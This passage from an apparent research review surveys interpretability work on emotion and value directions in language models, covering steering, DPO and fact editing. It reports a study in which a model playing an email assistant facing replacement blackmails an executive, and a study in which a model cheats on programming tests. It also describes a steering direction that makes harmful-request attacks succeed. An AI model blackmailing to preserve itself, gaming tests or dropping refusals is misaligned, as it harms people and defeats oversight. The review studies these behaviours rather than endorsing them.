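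The method would return one direction per emotion whether five or five thousand coordinates of the residual stream mattered. It would also do so if the model represented happiness quite differently in each topic, because averaging over 100 topics exaggerates whatever they share. Evidence that the "happy" direction is general therefore has to come from text that the researchers didn't use to build it.

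### Meaning and vocabulary

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on a large collection of other documents and found that the passages that scored highest for an emotion fitted it. This is encouraging, but sad passages also tend to contain sad words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well vocabulary alone could identify the emotion, using fixed word vectors like those in the pain study. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 that another researcher had produced with the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averages of the word vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% for guessing. Stories that avoid the word "grief" evidently still contain many words that usually appear near it.

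The better evidence comes from prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activity increased along the "afraid" direction and decreased along "calm". In a similar prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed, but in later layers the higher dose produced more activity along "terrified". Since the words are almost identical, the model must be combining the number with the rest of the sentence. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't be used to test this result or the effects of steering.

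### A valence axis among emotion concepts

The researchers used principal component analysis to find the axis along which the 171 directions differ most, then the axis at right angles to it along which they differ most. The first axis accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from emotions like panic to emotions like joy. For the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this axis correlated with pleasantness ratings at r = 0.81. The second axis accounts for 15% of the variance, and positions on it correlated with arousal ratings at r = 0.66.

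Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising. They think a simple embedding model might show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even just to the emotion words. Barenholtz cites earlier work that recovered ratings of valence and arousal from word vectors. So the axis is a sign that the method worked, but it could reflect how people use emotion words rather than anything specific to Claude.

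Valence also accounts for less than half of the differences between emotions. If the first two shares are 26% and 15% and no later share exceeds 15%, the effective rank is between about 5.6 and 10.8. The model's emotion concepts therefore differ in several ways besides pleasantness and intensity.

It is tempting to go further and treat joy and sadness as opposite ends of one bipolar scale, because their directions have a negative cosine. But this depends on the subtraction. Suppose that, compared with neutral text, happy stories differ by 1.4 units along an "emotional" direction and by 1 unit towards good, while sad stories differ by 1.4 units along the same direction and by 1 unit towards bad. The two differences have a cosine of

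$$\frac{1.4^2 - 1^2}{1.4^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.32$$

If researchers subtract the average of the two emotions instead of the neutral text, the shared part disappears and the cosine must be −1. With 171 emotions, subtracting the average only requires the dot products between different emotions to average slightly below zero. A strongly negative cosine between joy and sadness is therefore still a real finding, but it places them on opposite sides of the average emotion, not of a neutral state.

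In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) subtracted a neutral baseline and found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model tested. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence, but the shared baseline is a simpler explanation. If 20 averages were pure random noise, subtracting one equally noisy neutral average from all of them would produce a typical cosine of 0.5 between any two of the results. The positive cosines therefore don't show that small models lack a valence axis or that good and bad have separate systems.

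In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) included neutral text as its own category. They gave Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions to Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and asked the models to name the emotion. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two apart. They used the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions and drew a map from these distances.

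The emotions form a V on the map, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Psychologists see a similar shape in human ratings, because very pleasant and very unpleasant things both tend to be intense. If the first coordinate is valence and the second is arousal, with neutral at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and anger at (−1, 1), then the directions from neutral to joy and anger are at right angles. Separate systems for good and bad could also produce right angles, but valence on this map is a single, perfectly bipolar scale.

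Because of the V, distances along the curve can also exceed straight-line distances, by up to about 1.8 times for most pairs in Gemma. Choi and Weber describe the curvature as modest and consider straight directions a good approximation.

Choi and Weber also found a participation ratio of about 17 in Gemma, but this may reflect an accuracy measure close to its ceiling rather than emotions that vary in many independent ways. With 20 emotions, the ratio is automatically 19 if every pair is equally easy to tell apart. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy in every layer, so most of the distances between emotions were probably similar. More useful evidence is that in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, one axis stood out from the rest more than would be expected from shuffled data. Choi and Weber interpret this as a dominant valence-like axis.

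A dominant valence axis among emotion concepts doesn't show that the model has a common scale for decisions. The axis could reflect only knowledge of what the words mean, such as that joy is more pleasant than grief. A scale for decisions would also have to cover things that aren't emotions, such as tasks, risks and rewards, and the model's choices would have to depend on it. This would be true even if neuroscientists settled the debate about valence in the human brain.

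### Steering preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the link to choice with 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone commit fraud. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for every pair in both orders, and compared the logits of the two answers. From the results they gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system that chess players use. In separate prompts, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured activity along the emotion directions as it read the description. These are some of the results:

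| Activity | Elo score | Activity along "blissful" |
|---|---|---|
| Openly admit uncertainty or possible error | 2,885 | 0.004 |
| Be trusted with something important | 2,465 | 0.009 |
| Brainstorm wild ideas without constraints | 2,023 | 0.038 |
| Format data into tables and spreadsheets | 1,374 | 0.008 |
| Work on something genuinely boring | 1,159 | 0.023 |
| Help defraud elderly people of their savings | 583 | −0.009 |

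Across all 64 activities, the Elo score correlated with activation of "blissful" at 0.71 and of "hostile" at −0.74. Much of both correlations comes from the difference between harmful activities and the rest. Without the 16 activities that the researchers classed as unsafe or misaligned, the published values give correlations of about 0.50 and −0.51. The relationship is still clear among the remaining activities, but it has exceptions. The activity with the highest Elo score, admitting uncertainty, barely activates "blissful", while boring work activates it more than most activities do.

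Next, they chose half of the activities and added an emotion direction while the model read them, leaving the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the average Elo score of the steered activities by 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These shifts understate the effect on a choice between a steered activity and an unsteered one. The original 64 scores average exactly 1,500, as they do when one activity can gain points only at another's expense. If the new scores have the same average, a rise of 212 for one half means a fall of 212 for the other, so the gap between them moves by 424. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of preferring an activity that leads by Δ points is

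$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

If the model were equally likely to choose either of two activities, applying the "blissful" direction to one of them would therefore raise its chance of being chosen to about 92%, and applying "hostile" instead would lower it to about 3%.

The researchers repeated this with 35 emotions. Steering tended to raise preference when the emotion's activity had correlated positively with preference and lower it when the correlation had been negative, with larger changes for stronger correlations (r = 0.85). This is much better evidence than steering along a single direction, as in the Gemma study of pain and pleasure, because steering that merely disrupted the model would not produce this pattern.

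It is less clear what the steering changed. At the strength used, 0.5 times the average length of the residual stream, the model began to lose track of the activity. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people while steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called the fraud "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Part of the shift in preference may therefore have happened because the model mistook the steered activity for a different, more pleasant one when comparing it with an unsteered activity. Valence would still have affected the choice, but by changing what the model understood the option to be rather than how it evaluated an option it understood correctly.

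Emotion activity correlated with preference about equally in every layer, but steering with the emotion directions changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may use attention heads in those layers to read the valence of each option and choose between them.

A model also rated the valence of each emotion word. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with how strongly each emotion was associated with preference, so valence accounts for about 58% of the variation in that association. This fits the idea that the emotions influence preference partly through a shared valence component. One could test this directly by removing that component from each emotion direction and steering with what remains. If "blissful" and "hostile" then had little effect, valence alone would explain most of the result. The experiment covers only valence that is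 active while the model reads an option, so it doesn't show whether valence from earlier in a text affects a later choice.

### Behaviour that does not follow valence

Other behaviours followed valence less closely. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The early version attempted blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment, increased this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to 0%.

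Adding the "happy" or "sad" direction made blackmail less common, although on a simple scale of good and bad, pleasant and unpleasant emotions should have opposite effects. Adding "angry" made blackmail more common at low strengths and less common at high ones, where the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also made blackmail more common, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

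The researchers found a similar result for the "desperate" direction in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted this direction at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% of the time when they added it. So valence may strongly affect which activities the model chooses, while more specific emotion concepts affect whether it breaks a rule.

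### Whose emotion, and for how long

In all of these experiments, it matters whose emotion a direction represents. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that when Claude writes a story, the directions temporarily track the character's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" direction became active first when the model read a panicked email from the executive, and again when it considered its own situation as the assistant.

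To separate the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each assigned a random emotion. The direction for the person's emotion during the person's turns was almost the same as the direction for the AI's emotion during the AI's turns. The directions for the emotion of whoever was not speaking were nearly at right angles to these. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, but the researchers found no special set of directions for the Assistant, the character that Claude plays in conversation.

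The "other speaker" directions also seem to include the current speaker's likely reaction. The direction for an angry other speaker was most similar to the current speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" directions, and steering with it made the model apologise. High activity along a "sad" direction is weak evidence that something is bad for the Assistant, because the sadness may belong to the user or to a character in a story.

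The signals also change from token to token. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the message, such as one from a user nervous about AI. Emotion activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better (0.87) than activity at the end of the message did (0.59).

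Earlier context can affect the emotion directions while the model reads later text. In one prompt, a user says their marriage is going either well or badly, then mentions an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, activity along the "happy" direction still differed between the two versions while the model read about the party, and the difference was large again just before the reply. But these directions gave no evidence that the Assistant has an emotional state that stays active whatever the current text is about.

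The researchers tried to find such a state with a probe. They wrote dialogues that began with a description of one character's emotion, and varied whether the character showed it. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the emotion, out of 15, from activity while that character spoke. On dialogues they had held out, guessing would be right about 7% of the time:

| What the character does with the emotion | Accuracy |
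|---|---|
| Expresses it naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Sofroniew and colleagues doubted that these figures show that the model represents what a character feels when the character says nothing about it, although the figures alone suggest this. When they applied the probe to a large set of natural documents, its activity was very low, and the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The opening descriptions could also have helped the probe, because attention heads can copy information about a stated emotion to later tokens.

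In a related attempt, researchers found directions for what they call emotion deflection. The direction for anger deflection was active when characters said they weren't angry in situations where they might well be. Steering with these directions made characters deny an emotion, so the directions seem to represent concealment rather than a hidden feeling.

These negative results don't rule out a lasting state, since the model might represent one in a way that linear probes can't detect. The model might also not need a lasting state. In the eye-puff study, the mice's apparent emotional state depended on activity that continued for tens of seconds. A transformer can instead use attention to retrieve information from the token where an emotion was active when that information becomes relevant. An emotion could then influence a whole conversation without continuous activity. Researchers could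 test this by replacing the activity at those earlier tokens and checking whether the model's later behaviour changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on these representations. They say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise takes the study as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. In the terms used for the brain studies, the directions clearly carry semantic valence. The steering results show that this information can influence behaviour, but not whether there is any affective valence.

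### Circuits and pictures

The Anthropic study describes directions more than the components that produce them. Sofroniew and colleagues credit *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, by Wang and colleagues, with more detailed work on mechanisms. Wang and colleagues studied the neurons and attention heads behind emotional expression, and changed the emotional content of models' output by intervening on these circuits. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a single attention head can write to every coordinate of the residual stream at once. A few components could therefore produce a direction spread across thousands of coordinates.

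Very different directions can also have similar effects. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that process both text and images. They built two directions each for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, one from stories and one from pictures such as photographs of faces. Within each model, the text and image directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

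Yet adding a text direction while a model looked at a face changed the model's reading of the emotion about as much as adding the image direction did. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. One possible explanation is that later layers respond mainly to a component that both directions contain. Two directions of length 1 that share a component of length 0.5, and are otherwise at right angles, have a cosine of only 0.25. The steering results suggest that the text and image directions have much in common in the part that affects the output, though a researcher who looked only at the cosine might conclude that the model has separate concepts of anger for text and for images.

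Emotion directions from different models had cosines close to zero, as expected if each model has its own arbitrary axes. Xing and colleagues then learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's, using ordinary photographs and no emotion labels. After this mapping, the cosines between directions for matching emotions in two of the models were 0.40 to 0.55, and steering also worked across models.

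The main axis among the six emotions matched human ratings of valence fairly consistently, whether the directions came from stories or pictures, while its match with arousal ratings varied more. But happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, so an axis that only separated happiness from the other five would also correlate well with valence. Showing that text and images share a valence scale would require testing more pleasant emotions.

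## Values set by training and values set by a prompt

Two quite different directions for anger, one built from text and the other from pictures, had similar effects on a vision-language model. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a partial overlap of the same kind when they compared the named human values a model expresses by default with those it expresses because a prompt tells it to.

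They used ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across many cultures:

| Value | What people who hold it care about |
|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people close to them |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion |
| Security | Safety and stability |
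| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Values that go well together, such as benevolence and universalism, are neighbours, and values that tend to conflict, such as benevolence and achievement, lie on opposite sides.

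### Two vectors for each value

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening questions that people had asked chatbots. Their main models answered the questions with no instructions, and again with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling them to hold one of the values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value, and agreed with human judges 91.5% of the time. In each condition, the value vector is the average residual-stream activity for answers that expressed the value minus the average for answers that didn't.

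Both vectors probably capture more than the value itself. In the default condition, whether an answer expresses achievement depends a lot on the question, so the default vector may partly track the topic. For example, one answer that expressed achievement was a reply to someone who wanted a higher salary, and one that didn't was a reply to someone who wanted to stop judging themselves by their productivity. In the prompted condition, the model was always instructed to express the value, so the answers that expressed it were also the ones that followed the instruction. The prompted vector may therefore partly track whether the model followed instructions.

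Still, the vectors affect behavior as well as vocabulary. Han and colleagues used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it played text-based games that offer chances to behave unethically. The prompted power vector increased power-seeking by 11.3% and the default one by 6.6%, while both benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3%.

### How far the two overlap

The default and prompted vectors for the same value have a positive cosine, so they partly point the same way. To find out what each could do alone, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lay along the other:

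$$v_{default\ only} = v_{default} - \frac{v_{default}\cdot v_{prompted}}{v_{prompted}\cdot v_{prompted}}\;v_{prompted}$$

They then steered Qwen with all four vectors and tested it on Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each one. The table gives the average rise in score over ten values and five languages:

| Vector | Multiple choice (6-point scale) | Written answers (0 to 10) |
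|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the multiple-choice version, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect after the overlap between the two was removed, while the default vector kept 27%. With written answers, each kept about half. The multiple-choice result may exaggerate what is special about prompting. Every item describes someone who holds the value, so anything that made the model more agreeable would raise its scores on all ten values. One check would be to test whether the prompted-only vector for power also raises scores for benevolence.

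The comparison also depends on steering strength, because removing the overlap shortens a vector. At the higher of two strengths in Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted vector raised English multiple-choice scores by 1.02 with the overlap and by 1.75 without it, probably because the full vector had become too strong.

Han and colleagues also looked for the MLP neurons that contribute to the two vectors. They defined a shared axis, the main direction the vectors have in common, and a perpendicular contrast axis, along which the vectors differ. They then projected the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream onto the plane of these axes. They called the neurons with the longest projections (the top 15% in the main analysis) "value neurons". A value neuron counts as shared if its projection points within 30 degrees of the shared axis, and as default-only or prompted-only if its projection points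 within 30 degrees of the corresponding end of the contrast axis.

Any two vectors have a "shared" axis by this definition, even if they are at right angles, so its existence is not evidence of overlap. The neuron counts are better evidence. A neuron pointing in a random direction in the plane would be equally likely to fall into any of the three groups, but shared neurons outnumbered each of the other two groups at every threshold Han and colleagues tried. The number of shared neurons ranged from 5,663, when they kept the top 1% of neurons, to 36,929, when they kept the top 30%, so the number of value neurons in the model depends largely on the threshold researchers choose. An automated method for describing neurons found a recognisable value-related meaning in only 8.7% of these neurons at the strictest threshold and 5.0% at the loosest.

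Amplifying the shared neurons raised Qwen's multiple-choice scores by 1.44 on average, compared with 0.86 for the prompted-only neurons and 0.39 for the default-only ones. The shared group's larger size may explain some of this advantage. In a smaller Qwen model, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score.

The shared axes for the ten values also formed something like Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among them, so their effective rank, after subtracting their average, is at most about 3.7. The contrast axes formed no circle. This suggests that the shared part carries the meaning of the values, and that the values are related but don't all fall on one scale. However, the circle could reflect how people write about values instead of how the model evaluates anything, as could the valence axis among emotion words.

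### What a prompt adds

Default vectors led to more varied writing than prompted vectors. When Han and colleagues steered Qwen towards achievement with the default vector, its most frequent words included "work" and "project", whereas the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals". Without steering, answers were also more varied when there was no value prompt, so the difference probably came from the answers used to build the vectors.

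Subtracting the default vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values gave surprisingly similar differences. Their average pairwise cosine was 0.476, and a single direction accounted for 48% to 68% of the variation. The differences should have had little in common if prompting only strengthened the value in question.

Han and colleagues suspected that this common direction represents following instructions. They tested it on harmful requests that came with a system prompt urging the model to comply. On one set of requests, steering along the direction raised the success rate of these attacks from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama and from 27.0% to 89.0% in Qwen. Merely disrupting the models might also break their refusals, but it would be unlikely to make them better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, as steering did. Steering didn't help with strict formatting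 rules that the models seemed unable to follow anyway.

Each prompted vector, as Han and colleagues built it, also separates obeying from not obeying, which may explain why the same component appears for all ten values.

The same expressed value can therefore come from two partly different mechanisms. A model may answer kindly by default or because a prompt tells it to, and a researcher who studied only prompted answers could mistake obedience for default kindness. A useful further test would be to remove the instruction-following direction, which should weaken the prompted value more than the default one.

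The default vectors in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reflect everything the models had learned, so they can't show what a particular round of training changed. Researchers have to compare a model before and after training to see that. Han and colleagues did not train a model to hold a new value, although a summary of their paper for general readers concludes that training and prompting "are not simple substitutes".

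### Toxic neurons that training bypassed

Much of the work of this kind concerns toxicity and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, researchers give a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and train it to favour the preferred answer, y⁺, over the rejected one, y⁻. The training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

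Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to that copy during training.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small early model, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and ordinary text. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. Researchers often call this a "value vector", a name that comes from key-value storage and is unrelated to good or bad. Lee and colleagues trained a probe for toxicity and found the 128 neurons whose vectors were most similar to it. Several of these vectors promoted insults or swear words. Subtracting one of them in the last layer reduced the model's average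 toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Training had bypassed these neurons without removing them, so toxicity rose to 0.458 when Lee and colleagues made seven of them easier to activate by multiplying their input weights by ten.

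This reversal shows that the toxic neurons could still produce toxic text. It doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by quietening them, because amplifying such neurons tenfold might make almost any model toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this more directly. They took the original model, set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average level after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. They then did the same for all the neurons whose output DPO had moved away from toxicity, which were 52% to 58% of the total:

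| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share of the fall from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545, 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496, 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488, 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507, 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The small shares in the third column are good evidence that quietening the toxic neurons was only part of how DPO worked. The large shares in the last column are less informative because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had changed in the direction that reduces toxicity. Suppose 52,000 neurons each reduce toxicity by one unit and 48,000 each increase it by one. The net reduction is 4,000 units, but copying only the helpful changes gives a reduction of 52,000. Even random changes would reduce toxicity if only the helpful half were copied.

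Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO spreads small shifts across the network, so it only lightly masks harmful abilities. They also point out that toxicity may involve several directions, such as one for hate speech and another for abusive language, which a single probe would combine.

### Why a simple change can look diffuse

A change in activity across hundreds of thousands of neurons sounds complicated, but a single push can produce one. An MLP neuron takes the dot product of its input weights k with the residual stream x before applying its non-linear function. If training adds the same vector δ to the stream for every prompt, the result changes by

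$$k\cdot(x+\delta) - k\cdot x = k\cdot\delta$$

A single direction, δ, describes the whole change, but almost every neuron changes a little. The change is zero only for neurons whose input weights are exactly at right angles to δ. If the changes follow a bell curve, their participation ratio is about a third of the number of neurons, or roughly 4,800 of the 14,336 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

More recent work suggests that DPO may be close to this simple case. Building on 2025 work by Raina and colleagues, *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO's effect as approximately adding one fixed direction to the model's final hidden state. For two possible next tokens, the log of the ratio of their probabilities depends on how far the hidden state lies along a particular direction, so moving the state along that direction raises the preferred token's probability relative to the other's. This relationship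 is exact for a single pair of tokens, but the idea that DPO applies roughly the same shift to every prompt is only a local approximation.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single steering vector at one layer to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. As the effect passed through later layers, its direction spread out and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. A researcher who saw only the later activity could easily have missed that it came from one vector.

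Yang and colleagues' simple alternative to DPO changes neurons' activity by 1% to shift them away from toxicity. Applying this to 55% of Llama's neurons reduced toxicity to 0.241, the same score as DPO, although the model's text matched reference passages slightly less well.

Training may also spread a change across many neurons because this keeps the sum of squared changes small. Suppose 10,000 neurons have equal influence on an output that has to move by 1. If changing one neuron by 1 is enough, the sum is 1. Changing all of them by 0.0001 has the same effect on the output, but the sum is 0.0001. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model favours small changes of this kind. This is a conjecture, because the penalty applies to the model's outputs, not directly to its weights. But ordinary gradient descent also tends to spread changes out, because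 each step adjusts every weight in proportion to its influence.

A compact change can also have broad effects on behaviour if many later components respond to it. Han and colleagues' instruction-following direction affected both refusals and translation. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports producing this broad change by adding steering vectors built from the average difference in activity between the trained and original models. The number of units that change is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour has changed.

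### Finding a fact and editing it

The place where a model holds some information may not be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts, such as that Paris is in France. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which they added noise to the name "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time. The more this helped the model give the right answer, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry.

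They then used an editing method called ROME, which rewrites weights in one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they compared the tracing result for a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

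These figures may understate tracing's value, because edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the others to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than the first figures that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, at least for simple facts in models of this size.

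Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. Wang and Veitch later found that intervening on randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as intervening on heads chosen by localisation.

Other researchers questioned whether facts have a fixed location. Chen and colleagues found that different wordings of the same fact could point to different neurons. Niu and colleagues applied a method for finding "knowledge neurons" to grammatical patterns and found neurons for those too. Changing the neurons usually shifted the model's probabilities without changing its answer.

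Information can also be easiest to read in one place but affect behaviour in another. Sharma and Le found that information about people's demographic characteristics was prominent in language models' early layers, but interventions on it affected the output mostly when made in later layers. If value signals behave similarly, the layer with the best probe for benevolence may not be the layer where benevolence influences a choice, or the best one to retrain.

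## Hidden valence and the choice between two places

A value signal active at one point in a text can still matter later. The Anthropic study of emotion directions left open whether activity early in a conversation can influence a later choice independently of the words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this by steering models towards good or bad while the models processed text about one of two places. They then switched the steering off and asked the models to choose between the two.

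Any such influence has to pass through the KV cache. When a transformer reads a token, each attention head computes a key and a value for it. (This "value" has nothing to do with good and bad.) At a later token, the head computes a query q, compares it with the key k of every token so far, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values u:

$$\text{head output} = \sum_j a_j u_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{n}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{n}}}$$

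Here n is the length of a key. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. If researchers steer a model while it reads a passage, the stored keys and values change but the words stay the same.

### Two zones and two channels

Berg and Kaiser built a direction for the valence of content from short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 56 passages for each of four good states (contentment, flow, relief and serenity) and four bad ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They subtracted the average activity for the bad passages from the average for the good ones, then removed the ten directions in which neutral passages varied most. Because they pooled all eight states, the experiments can't show whether relief and serenity, for example, share a direction.

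They added this direction at each model's middle layer, using the strongest dose that shifted the text's valence and left most of the text coherent. In OLMo-2-32B, their main model, a full dose was 30% of the typical length of the residual stream vector.

In the first experiment, a model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it writes a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steer it during its visits to one zone, chosen at random, and not during its visits to the other. With steering off, they ask which zone it would like to continue in. The choice margin is

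$$m = \log p(\text{steered zone}) - \log p(\text{other zone})$$

Steering changes what the model writes, so this experiment alone can't show that hidden activity matters. Under negative steering, OLMo described flickering lights and a sense of dread in one zone and chose the other, as any reader of its descriptions might have done. Berg and Kaiser therefore also had the model reread the same conversation without steering, which leaves only the words to influence the choice. In a second experiment, the model wrote every description without steering, and they steered it only while it reread the passages about one zone:

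| When the model writes | When it rereads | What can favour the steered zone |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on | No rereading; original cache kept | Words and hidden state |
| Steering on | Steering off | Words |
| Steering off | Steering on | Hidden state |

In one conversation from the second experiment, OLMo had described Zone W6 as cosy and Zone H0 as sterile. Full positive steering raised its margin in favour of W6 from 1.78 to 3.53, which corresponds to a rise in the chance of choosing W6 over H0 from 86% to 97%. OLMo would probably have chosen W6 without steering, so counting choices would often miss the influence that the margin shows.

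### How specific the effect is

With the words held fixed, positive steering moved the margin towards the steered zone and negative steering moved it away, in proportion to the steering strength. Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect in five of the seven open models they tested: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was weak or inconsistent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, averaging close to zero.

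Steering might also just make a zone's name easier to say. To check, the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If valence moves the margin by a and a general pull towards the name moves it by b, the two questions give

$$\Delta m_{continue} = a + b, \qquad \Delta m_{avoid} = -a + b, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta m_{continue} - \Delta m_{avoid}\right)$$

The effect reversed in every model that had shown one. This is a much better test than the points game with Gemma-2, where threatened pain and promised pleasure favoured the same answer. On the combined measure, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models, although in Qwen3-32B the whole effect came from the "avoid" question.

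A random direction may have no meaning to the model, so Berg and Kaiser also built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these shifted the choice less than valence did. Some shifted it the same way with either sign, as if the model avoided any steering. A few failed to shift the model's answers even when it was asked directly about its surroundings, which slightly weakens the comparison.

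The effect didn't require descriptions. When each visit contained only a statement that the model was in the zone, followed by an empty reply, the valence direction still beat all the random directions in every model except Gemma-3-27B.

The result in Gemma may be weak because Berg and Kaiser steered the model at layer 31, after the layers where a change in evaluation can still affect the choice. Gilg and colleagues steered the same model's choices between tasks by adding their preference direction to the words describing each task, and this worked best in layers 17 to 26. The two studies also used different directions and different kinds of choice, so repeating the zone experiment at layer 23 would help test whether the layer explains the weak result.

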